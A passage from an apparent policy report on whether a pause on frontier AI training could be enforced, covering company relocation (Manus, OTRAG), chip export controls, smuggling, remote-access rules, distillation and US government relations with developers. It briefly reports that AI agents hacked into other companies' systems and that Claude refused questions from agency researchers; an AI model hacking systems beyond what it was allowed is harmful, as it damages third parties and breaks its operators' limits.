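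### The Manus case

No frontier developer has yet tried to leave its home country against the government's wishes. The closest case is Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore in 2025.

Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. In July Manus closed its offices in China, laid off dozens of employees, and then moved its operations to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, reincorporated there. The move got around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese restrictions on sending technology and capital abroad.

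Beijing did not visibly react until Meta announced on 29 December that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. The Straits Times' *Beijing's long arm hangs over Meta-Manus deal* reported that the Chinese government was reviewing the sale within ten days. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two of Manus's founders who lived in Singapore, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials there questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* reported that neither had been charged.

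On 27 April the commission prohibited the investment and ordered the parties to withdraw from the sale, which they had already completed. It was unclear how China could enforce the order against a company in Singapore, where Manus employees were already working in Meta's offices. According to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, a person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to undo and that the order was mainly a warning to others.

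After the order, Meta maintained that the purchase was legal but began to undo it, and from the start of June it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Later that month, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion. Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

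On 11 August Manus announced that it would soon be independent again and that some users' data from after the purchase had to be deleted to satisfy regulators (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*). It formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. In October, Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (The Standard, *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit*).

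China reversed the sale of Manus but not its move to Singapore, where the company was still based when it announced the separation. Beijing's best leverage seems to have been over the two founders, who were in China because they had answered a summons. The government would have had less leverage if they had stayed in Singapore. It also had some leverage over the business, because affiliates such as Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology were still registered in China. Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, concluded that regulators no longer look only at where a company is incorporated and may also consider where its technology came from, where its main research took place, and the founders' nationality. A home state that takes this view can claim authority over a company long after it has left.

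The Manus case is weak evidence about whether a frontier developer could move. Manus does not produce its own AI model, and its agent runs on Western language models, as The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* explains. It therefore had no frontier weights to export and no large stock of training chips to ship, so it was much easier to move than OpenAI or Anthropic would be.

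China's slow response is also discouraging for anyone planning to enforce a pause. China ordered the sale undone about nine months after the Chinese offices closed, and Manus was not independent again until four months later. In that time, a company with enough chips could have finished four three-month training runs. China might have acted sooner if the move had broken an international agreement, but in 2025 it either did not notice the danger or did not think the company worth stopping.

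China has since tried to make leaving harder. Earlier in 2026 it began restricting foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. By September some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to go abroad, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that new rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July.

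In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the proposal applies when a restricted model is installed abroad, but not when foreigners use one over the internet. The proposal suits a pause better than the American letter of June did, because it distinguishes a company that sells a service to foreigners from one that moves its technology abroad.

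Beijing has thus tried hardest to keep staff, the one thing Woodruff thinks Washington could not hold. An American president has much less power over where citizens travel, and would usually need a criminal case to keep an engineer in the country. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* reports that founders still move to Singapore despite the Chinese controls, though more discreetly. Some set up companies with both Chinese and foreign founders. Others arrive with little more than an idea and build the business outside China from the start, which is harder for a government to stop than the export of existing technology.

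### Moving only part of a company

Most companies that want to escape a rule do not need to move. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google Books, which lets people search scanned books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a generous exception for fair use, and then also offered the service in Europe. Scanning them in Europe might have infringed copyright there. An AI developer could similarly train a model in a host state outside the pause and sell it in its home market, unless the home state also banned the finished product.

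Host states have reasons to welcome such arrangements. Lancieri and colleagues describe how a company can share the profits of evading regulation with the country it moves to, through salaries, taxes and exports, and so encourage that country to keep its rules loose. In their example, Ireland's low taxes and light regulation attracted technology companies, while other EU countries bore much of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then offered similar incentives. A few large data centres would employ far fewer people than a European headquarters, but a government might also value early access to the models.

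Chinese companies already make heavy use of foreign subsidiaries and foreign computers. The Financial Times found that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all of which are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely links to the Chinese military. The Atlantic Council explains that export law in July 2026 did not restrict AI services to such subsidiaries, so the parent companies could obtain them legally. According to the Hindustan Times, the company Megaspeed used Singapore as a base to provide computing power to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. In November, Washington targeted such arrangements with a rule on Chinese access to AI chips in overseas data centres (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

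These cases show that a determined company can get compute abroad. They are weaker evidence that a company can defy its own government. The United States was trying to keep the technology from Alibaba, but it had to work through sellers and subsidiaries because it does not govern the parent company. China does govern it, and has far less reason to object to a Chinese company using foreign chips. An American developer that set up a foreign subsidiary to train above a cap would still have its executives, offices and shareholders at home, where a government enforcing the pause could punish them. This partial move would be much safer if the home government were willing to ignore it.

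Companies that make spyware, which secretly collects information from phones and computers, are a closer comparison because they have sometimes evaded their own governments' rules. An Atlantic Council project mapped the market from 1992 to 2024 and found that companies routinely set up subsidiaries abroad to get around export controls, a practice it calls "jurisdiction hopping". QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales. Founders and employees of companies that attracted scrutiny often reappeared at new ones.

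The Atlantic Council recommends that AI policy follow people and investors as well as company names. That makes sense for a small violator of a low cap, which could change its name and country as easily as a spyware company does. A developer training at today's frontier would find it harder to hide, because it would have to connect a very large data centre to an electricity grid, while a spyware company needs only programmers and ordinary computers.

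### A private rocket company in Zaire and Libya

OTRAG, a West German rocket company of the 1970s and 1980s, is in some ways a better precedent than the Khan network because it was a legal business with private investors and an openly stated commercial purpose. The engineer Lutz Kayser founded it in the mid-1970s to launch satellites cheaply on rockets built from bundles of identical, mass-produced tubes. West Germany had no suitable launch site and had accepted postwar limits on making long-range missiles, so OTRAG leased a vast test range in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, from the government of Mobutu Sese Seko.

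OTRAG began test launches in Zaire in 1977. The Soviet Union accused West Germany of using the company as cover for a missile programme, and France was also uneasy about German rockets. OTRAG denied any military purpose, but a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can in principle carry a warhead, and nobody could prove what a future customer would do with it. Zaire ended the arrangement in 1979 under foreign pressure. OTRAG then moved to Libya, where it resumed testing in the early 1980s. Muammar Gaddafi's interest in missiles made Libya a more alarming host than Zaire, and the West German government came under pressure to restrain the company. OTRAG pulled out, leaving behind equipment that Libya kept, and closed later in the decade without having put a satellite into orbit.

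Diplomatic pressure on its hosts and its home state did most to end OTRAG's work abroad. The Missile Technology Control Regime, the main group of countries that coordinates missile export controls, was not formed until 1987. The case supports the view that other governments can act against a relocated company by pressing its host and home states, even when the company has broken no law. But the pressure took years to work, and after the first host yielded, OTRAG found a second one that worried its opponents more. The delay did little harm because OTRAG was short of money and still a long way from a working product. A frontier developer would arrive with a working product, and its host would have more to lose by sending it away.

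## Whether control of AI chips can hold where control of centrifuge parts failed

A company that has left its home state still needs chips, so governments that wanted to stop it would try to cut off its supply. Governments have tried to block sales of centrifuge parts since the 1970s, but Pakistan, Iran and North Korea obtained them anyway. AI chips are much harder to make than centrifuge parts, and far fewer firms make them. But traders can resell the chips, and developers can rent them.

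### Why nuclear supply controls leaked

Most centrifuge parts and materials also have innocent uses. The aluminium parts that SCOPE made for Libya looked like parts for many other machines, and no export control covered the metal. A list of every such item would have covered many of the goods used in ordinary engineering, so supplier governments listed the more specialised goods and relied on exporters' honesty for the rest.

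Even the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls had many makers. Belfield cites a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each good, and every one of them has to refuse a buyer to keep the good from him. Suppose each maker had a 98 per cent chance of turning down an illicit order, independently of the others. All of them would refuse about 89 per cent of the time if there were six makers, but only about 30 per cent of the time if there were 59.

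The Nuclear Suppliers Group is also voluntary. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own licensing law and faces no penalty for lax enforcement. Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and Pakistan did not belong to the group when the Khan network was filling Libya's order. Germany, Switzerland, South Africa and Turkey were members, but people or firms from all four worked on the order.

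Weak controls in transit states, particularly in Dubai's free zone, made the problem worse. Governments strengthened the rules after big failures, especially the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and of Khan's network, as Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, but by then the goods had already moved.

### Whether a determined state needs suppliers at all

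Better enforcement might have closed some of these gaps, but Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that technology controls could no longer prevent proliferation. Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer who had advised the US State Department, claimed that nearly every state can build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. The requirements for making a bomb have barely changed in half a century, while ordinary workshops have become much better.

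Kemp's evidence is mainly historical. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He concluded that the technical barrier had disappeared by the end of the 1980s (MIT News, *3 Questions*). According to Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the number at 14 and quotes Kemp's view that "many or most of today's developing countries" could arguably find the necessary people and resources. A small secret plant is also hard to detect from a distance.

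Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes Kemp's concession that the controls force a state to develop its own machines, spend time fixing them and perhaps settle for lower performance. Kemp also thinks that some governments, most clearly Libya's and possibly Iraq's, run research too badly to succeed. But he expects controls only to delay most states, and would put more effort into changing why governments want a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and never built weapons. Both are rich industrial countries, so their success with centrifuges is weaker evidence about poorer ones.

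Montgomery offers the best reply, arguing partly from Kemp's own figures that the spread of Khan's centrifuges slowed proliferation. URENCO had abandoned the centrifuge design before Khan stole it, and the plans he took were incomplete and inaccurate. They also came without the designers' tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot write down. Pakistan dropped plans for a simpler machine in favour of Khan's and took six years to complete the design, by Kemp's estimate, against an average of two years for countries that developed simple centrifuges on their own. Iran and Libya had the same difficulties. Because Khan's customers all used the same parts, intelligence agencies knew what to look for, which helped them intercept shipments and later sabotage Iran's plant.

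That seems too strong. Iran had 19,000 centrifuges by 2014, and North Korea was probably making the better Pakistani type by 2009. Montgomery's evidence shows that having a design is a long way from having a working plant, and that a buyer who relies on a secret network is easier to watch. But neither point refutes Kemp's argument, because the quickest programmes it describes had no foreign supplier to watch.

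### Few makers, for now

Chip controls start from a much stronger position. Belfield finds that many steps of the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. If three makers each had the same 98 per cent chance of refusing an illicit order, all three would refuse it 94 per cent of the time. The controls can also be narrow, because state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips. Belfield thinks governments could start a register of these chips with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

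AI chips are also easier to recognise. SCOPE's parts could pass for oil-industry equipment, but a rack of Nvidia processors could not. The main exception is at the foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. In 2024, TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after analysts found a chip matching one of Sophgo's orders inside a Huawei AI processor. (Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.)

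American rules now require foundries to presume that certain advanced chips are for data centres unless they can show otherwise. A rule of November 2026 narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption when the chip's designer is not approved, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This burden is practical for chips because so few foundries can make them, whereas imposing it on everyone who could machine an aluminium tube for a centrifuge would have been hopeless.

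How long this concentration will last is less certain. Belfield expects it to continue for the foreseeable future, because it took companies decades and trillions of dollars to build, and several near-monopolies still earn high margins despite rivals' attempts to compete. Horowitz and Kahn expect it to end, and write in AI Frontiers that slightly less sophisticated but still highly effective expertise is already spreading quickly.

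The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Belfield, at least for the best chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China, so Chinese manufacturers are still buying a great deal of foreign equipment. Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad and, if prosecutors are right, have bought billions of dollars' worth of smuggled ones. They would have little reason to do so if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful.

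China can nonetheless make AI chips in quantity. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 that year. The figure is old, and it came from an official with an interest in showing that the controls worked. But if each chip were half as fast as an Nvidia H100, 200,000 of them could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months, more than ten times the compute that trained GPT-4. Output may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT wants 30 per cent of the world market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, by 2030. AI chips need a specialised form of DRAM, and a sales target is weak evidence that CXMT can make it well.

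A training pause would also make Kemp's argument more relevant to chips. In an open race, a country trying to catch up has to match leaders who buy better chips every year. Under a pause, it would only have to exceed a fixed cap. Exceeding a cap of 10^24 or 10^26 operations would take the same amount of computing in ten years as it does today, while more countries learned to make adequate chips. Centrifuge controls failed in this way. Chip controls would fail soonest under a low cap, which a developer could break with a few hundred chips of a kind that China can already make.

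### How many chips smugglers move

The supply of AI chips is concentrated only until they leave the factory. Nvidia's chips then go to server makers, distributors, cloud companies and data centres in many countries, so a buyer has far more potential sellers than Belfield's count of one to three suggests. More recent evidence also makes it hard to maintain that diversion is "relatively small and insignificant", which Belfield wrote in 2024 was the finding of most assessments.

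Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and estimates vary widely. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Criminal cases give a minimum, provided the allegations are true, because they leave out smuggling that investigators have not found.

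In December 2025, prosecutors in Texas announced that a company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Super Micro is not a defendant, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. On 1 October, the authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of another Californian company, over an alleged $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

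The table converts these sums into rough estimates of computing power, using MIRI's price of about $31,000 per H100 and the working rate assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, because servers contain other costly parts and newer chips cost more and do more.

| Source of chips | Number, as H100s | Possible training run in three months | Multiple of MIRI's 10^24 cap |
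|---|---|---|---|
| Lui case, $300 million | about 10,000 | 3 × 10^25 operations | 30 |
| Super Micro case, $2.5 billion | about 80,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 250 |
| Grunewald and Fist's median for 2024 | 140,000 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 440 |
| One million chips, fewer than Woodruff thinks a frontier company would have to move | 1,000,000 | 3.2 × 10^27 | 3,200 |

The table assumes that one developer gets all the chips and runs them together, whereas smugglers probably sell to many buyers. Even so, smuggling on the scale of the Lui case could supply a training run larger than GPT-4's. No known smuggling operation could equip a company competing at the frontier, which needs millions of chips and regular replacements. During a pause, though, a holdout could train more slowly, and the 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case could perform about 10^27 operations in a year.

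Legal sales can be as large as the smuggling. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in the three months to October from selling less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region, almost as much as the whole Super Micro case involved. Nvidia said it had by then stopped selling the H200, the best chip it had a licence to sell to China. A chip embargo against a company's host state would depend first on whether Washington wanted to give up that kind of income.

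Enforcement has increased but is slow. Business Today reported in *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* that the Justice and Commerce departments said in November they had charged 17 people in six investigations. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed, the Singapore company that provided computing power to Chinese customers, in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents and Singapore's police inspected Megaspeed. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed in their November statement.

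By December, prosecutors had sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed and the Super Micro servers, treating it as a witness rather than a suspect, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. Some of the investigations may end without charges, and a developer could finish several training runs in the time this inquiry has taken. But Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after investigators asked for its records. When one company makes most of the chips, its refusal to sell can take effect long before a prosecution does, whereas no single supplier could have cut off the Khan network.

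### Malaysia, then and now

American officials now see Malaysia, where SCOPE was based in the Khan case, as a possible route for AI chips. In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry applied the catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 to high-performance AI chips of American origin. A catch-all control covers goods that are not on a control list when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden use. The ministry required a permit to export the chips or send them through Malaysia, and anyone who knew or suspected that the chips would be misused had to notify it at least 30 days before shipment.

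A catch-all clause would have done little to stop the Libyan order if SCOPE's managers really did not know what they were making. It should work better for AI chips, because a trader who handles them can hardly claim not to know what they are, even if he can claim not to know the buyer's plans. It also places a duty on the transit country, where controls on Khan's goods had been weakest. To use the clause against a corporate holdout, Malaysia would have to treat training above the cap as a forbidden use, and it would need a separate order to cover chips from a Chinese manufacturer.

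The US government evidently thought the Malaysian measure was not enough. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", The Vanguard USA reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group has no power to threaten. That month Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their electricity use. The electricity figures may prove more useful, since a large cluster needs a lot of power whoever officially owns it.

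### Checking where chips are

Belfield proposes that governments give each advanced chip a unique identity, record its owners, audit suppliers at random and eventually require security features in the chip itself. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a version of this for chips abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as three options in the draft.

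In a signal check, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This could distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Beijing, but not identify a building.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source is Foster, who wants the bill to pass. If he reported the conversation accurately, Nvidia's statement should count for more than the association's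 doubts, because Nvidia knows its own chips and had little commercial reason to volunteer for regulation.

As of early December 2026, the bill is not yet law but probably soon will be, because congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Two other measures, on chip sales to China and sales of chip-making equipment, would go with it. Eastland's sources say all three changed little in the negotiations. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March version that gives the government up to a year to impose the checks and lets it choose the method. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that this version requires only "periodic" audits, whereas inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice.

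The bill would leave a bigger gap during a pause, because it covers only chips that are exported, or transferred within a foreign country. It would not apply to a company that refused a pause in the United States and trained on chips it had bought there. A location check also cannot show what a chip is computing. Belfield describes a proposal that might help, in which an auditor sends cryptographic problems to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run.

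### Renting instead of buying

A developer that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that this service fell outside export law because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The rule of November 2026 changed that. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

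The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for such a customer. Data centres already serving these customers have 90 days to get a licence.

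The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. At the table's working rate, 750 chips could perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations in three months. A Chinese customer could therefore stay within the limit and still train a model with more than twice the computation MIRI's cap allows. The threshold makes sense for slowing a rival at the frontier, but it is much too high to enforce a strict pause.

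The rule would also miss most corporate holdouts, because it depends on where a customer has its headquarters rather than on what it trains. Under this test, an American developer could rent a data centre in the Gulf without a licence, and so could one that had reincorporated in Saudi Arabia. Companies with American headquarters are also exempt from the new licences for Malaysia and the other four countries if the exporter reports the transaction. The government could extend the rule to anyone training above a cap, and data centres would already have procedures for checking their customers. But its authority to do so could be challenged. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a separate bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

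The rule is too recent to judge in practice. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, Tom's Hardware reports, but it is unclear how well that worked. Renting chips may be safer than selling them if the data centre is in a country that has joined the pause. The data centre can cut off a customer in the middle of a training run, whereas a seller has to find a chip before taking it back.

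### Copied weights and distillation

Chip controls restrict the training of new models but have little effect on who gets a copy of an existing one. The November rule removed the Biden-era export classification for model weights, so the government would have to write to a company about a particular model, as it did to Anthropic in June.

Stolen model weights would be far more useful than Khan's stolen centrifuge designs. Montgomery lists several things that stop buyers from using technology they have acquired, including missing tacit knowledge, a lack of suitable industry and poor management. All of these slowed Khan's customers, but they would matter much less to someone who stole a model's weights, because running a finished model takes only fairly common engineering skills.

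Improving the stolen model would be harder. The weights do not include the training data or a record of failed experiments, and much of what the original researchers know is tacit. A thief without good researchers might be stuck with a model that slowly went out of date. A company that had moved abroad with its own weights would probably have some of the people who made them, so it would have much less difficulty.

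Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, falls somewhere between stealing the weights and starting from nothing. Like Khan's drawings, the result is incomplete, because the new model can miss abilities that the questions did not test. But distillation requires only access to the original model and enough compute to train the copy. Customs officers cannot intercept it because it needs no stolen file or smuggled chips, so the developer has to notice the misuse, as Anthropic says it did with Alibaba.

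During a pause, distillation would let more companies overtake the leaders by breaking a cap on large training runs, though distillation itself would not break the cap.

A holdout that already has a model's weights also needs fewer chips. Reaching the limit for post-training in MIRI's draft, 10^23 operations, would take about 32 H100s three months and cost about $1 million. A company that already had a frontier model could break the limit with a few racks of equipment. Belfield's system is for large concentrations of chips and would leave small-scale computing mostly alone.

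## Whether governments would restrain their own leading AI companies

The US government can act against a leading AI company when it wants to. In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its models, but the letter concerned who could use them. Stopping an American company from training a better model would be harder politically, because the government wants that model. Pakistan was in a similar position with Khan, and pardoned him the day after he confessed.

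### Reasons to shelter a leading company

Rivalry with China is the reason American officials give most openly for not restraining AI companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an administration that has consistently tried to win an AI race and remove rules that might slow American companies. President Trump's statements in September fit that description. By the middle of the month he had rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the country needed only a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI (AP, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*).

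In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. Its job is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead. In early December, the Czech news site iDNES.cz reported in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) that Trump still thinks nobody can put a brake on AI development.

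The armed forces have their own reasons to want better models. In February, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that military and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. A pause would also cost investors money. Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November, so the losses would reach many more people than its early backers.

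Companies can also weaken rules before governments adopt them. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to examine powerful models before their release. Trump was about to sign it but held off after industry objected, according to a consultant quoted by PPC Land. The version he signed in June asks for about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported, and companies can decline to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026).

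CSIS found a similar pattern in the American states, where strict bills failed and bills close to existing industry practice became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the later bills that CSIS studied in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York has that requirement. New York and California also dropped mandatory outside evaluations from their final laws, although Illinois kept them. States that won't require a shutdown capability seem unlikely to forbid companies from training the models.

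### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

The most serious clash so far between the US government and a frontier developer was over safety limits the government wanted removed. Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's side in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) would buy AI only from companies that accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

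According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and force the company to drop the exceptions by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Amodei refused despite the threats, and noted that the last two were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

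On 3 March, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic from his department's supply chain under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the ruling left the military free to choose another supplier, but the government could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it.

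A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that the model might refuse to cooperate during active operations, and did not require any hostile intent. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings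 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into a tool against American companies whose restrictions get in the government's way. That would give Washington more power over what it buys from AI developers, but the law doesn't let it decide what they train. Judge Lin's ruling also suggests that a holdout that had criticised a pause could go to court and claim that an order aimed at it alone was retaliation. That claim would be much weaker against a cap that applied to every developer.

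The punishment has not made Anthropic change its terms. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has assessed that estimate. Investors still bought a record amount of its stock in November. The morning after the listing, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the shares were then trading at around $87, down from a first-day close of $97 but above the offer price of $83. They had been falling since opening at $111.50, so Michael's remarks may have had little to do with the decline.

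The department also found it hard to do without Claude. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after talks with the company broke down. In May, Michael described Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and fixing software flaws, as a separate national security matter for the whole government.

The dispute does not show that Anthropic could defy a pause as successfully. Training above a legal cap would be illegal, so the government could use police and criminal courts against the company. It had no grounds to use either here, because a company can legally refuse to sell on a customer's terms. The dispute is better evidence of what the government wants, since in 2026 it put heavy pressure on Anthropic to accept fewer limits.

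### The White House Accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and some chief executives were calling for slower development. Trump responded on 29 September with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding" but which has no legal force. The six signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Their companies rent out much of the compute that developers use.

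The Accord asks each company to set up four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

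The accord does not limit how large a model a company may train. It also does not name a common auditor or a standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed that the companies would form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that January date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

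The Accord could still help a later pause. An auditor who already had access to a company's training systems would be well placed to check whether it was obeying a cap. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the text also says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. At present, though, a company hires its own auditor and could legally end the arrangement, although doing so would break its promise.

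### Whether a disaster or a treaty would change this

Those who expect governments to become stricter usually expect something to go badly wrong first. One of Chesterman's examples is the IAEA, which governments created in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but not until 1957. He also cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to show that countries sometimes act quickly, and climate change to show that scientific agreement is not enough.

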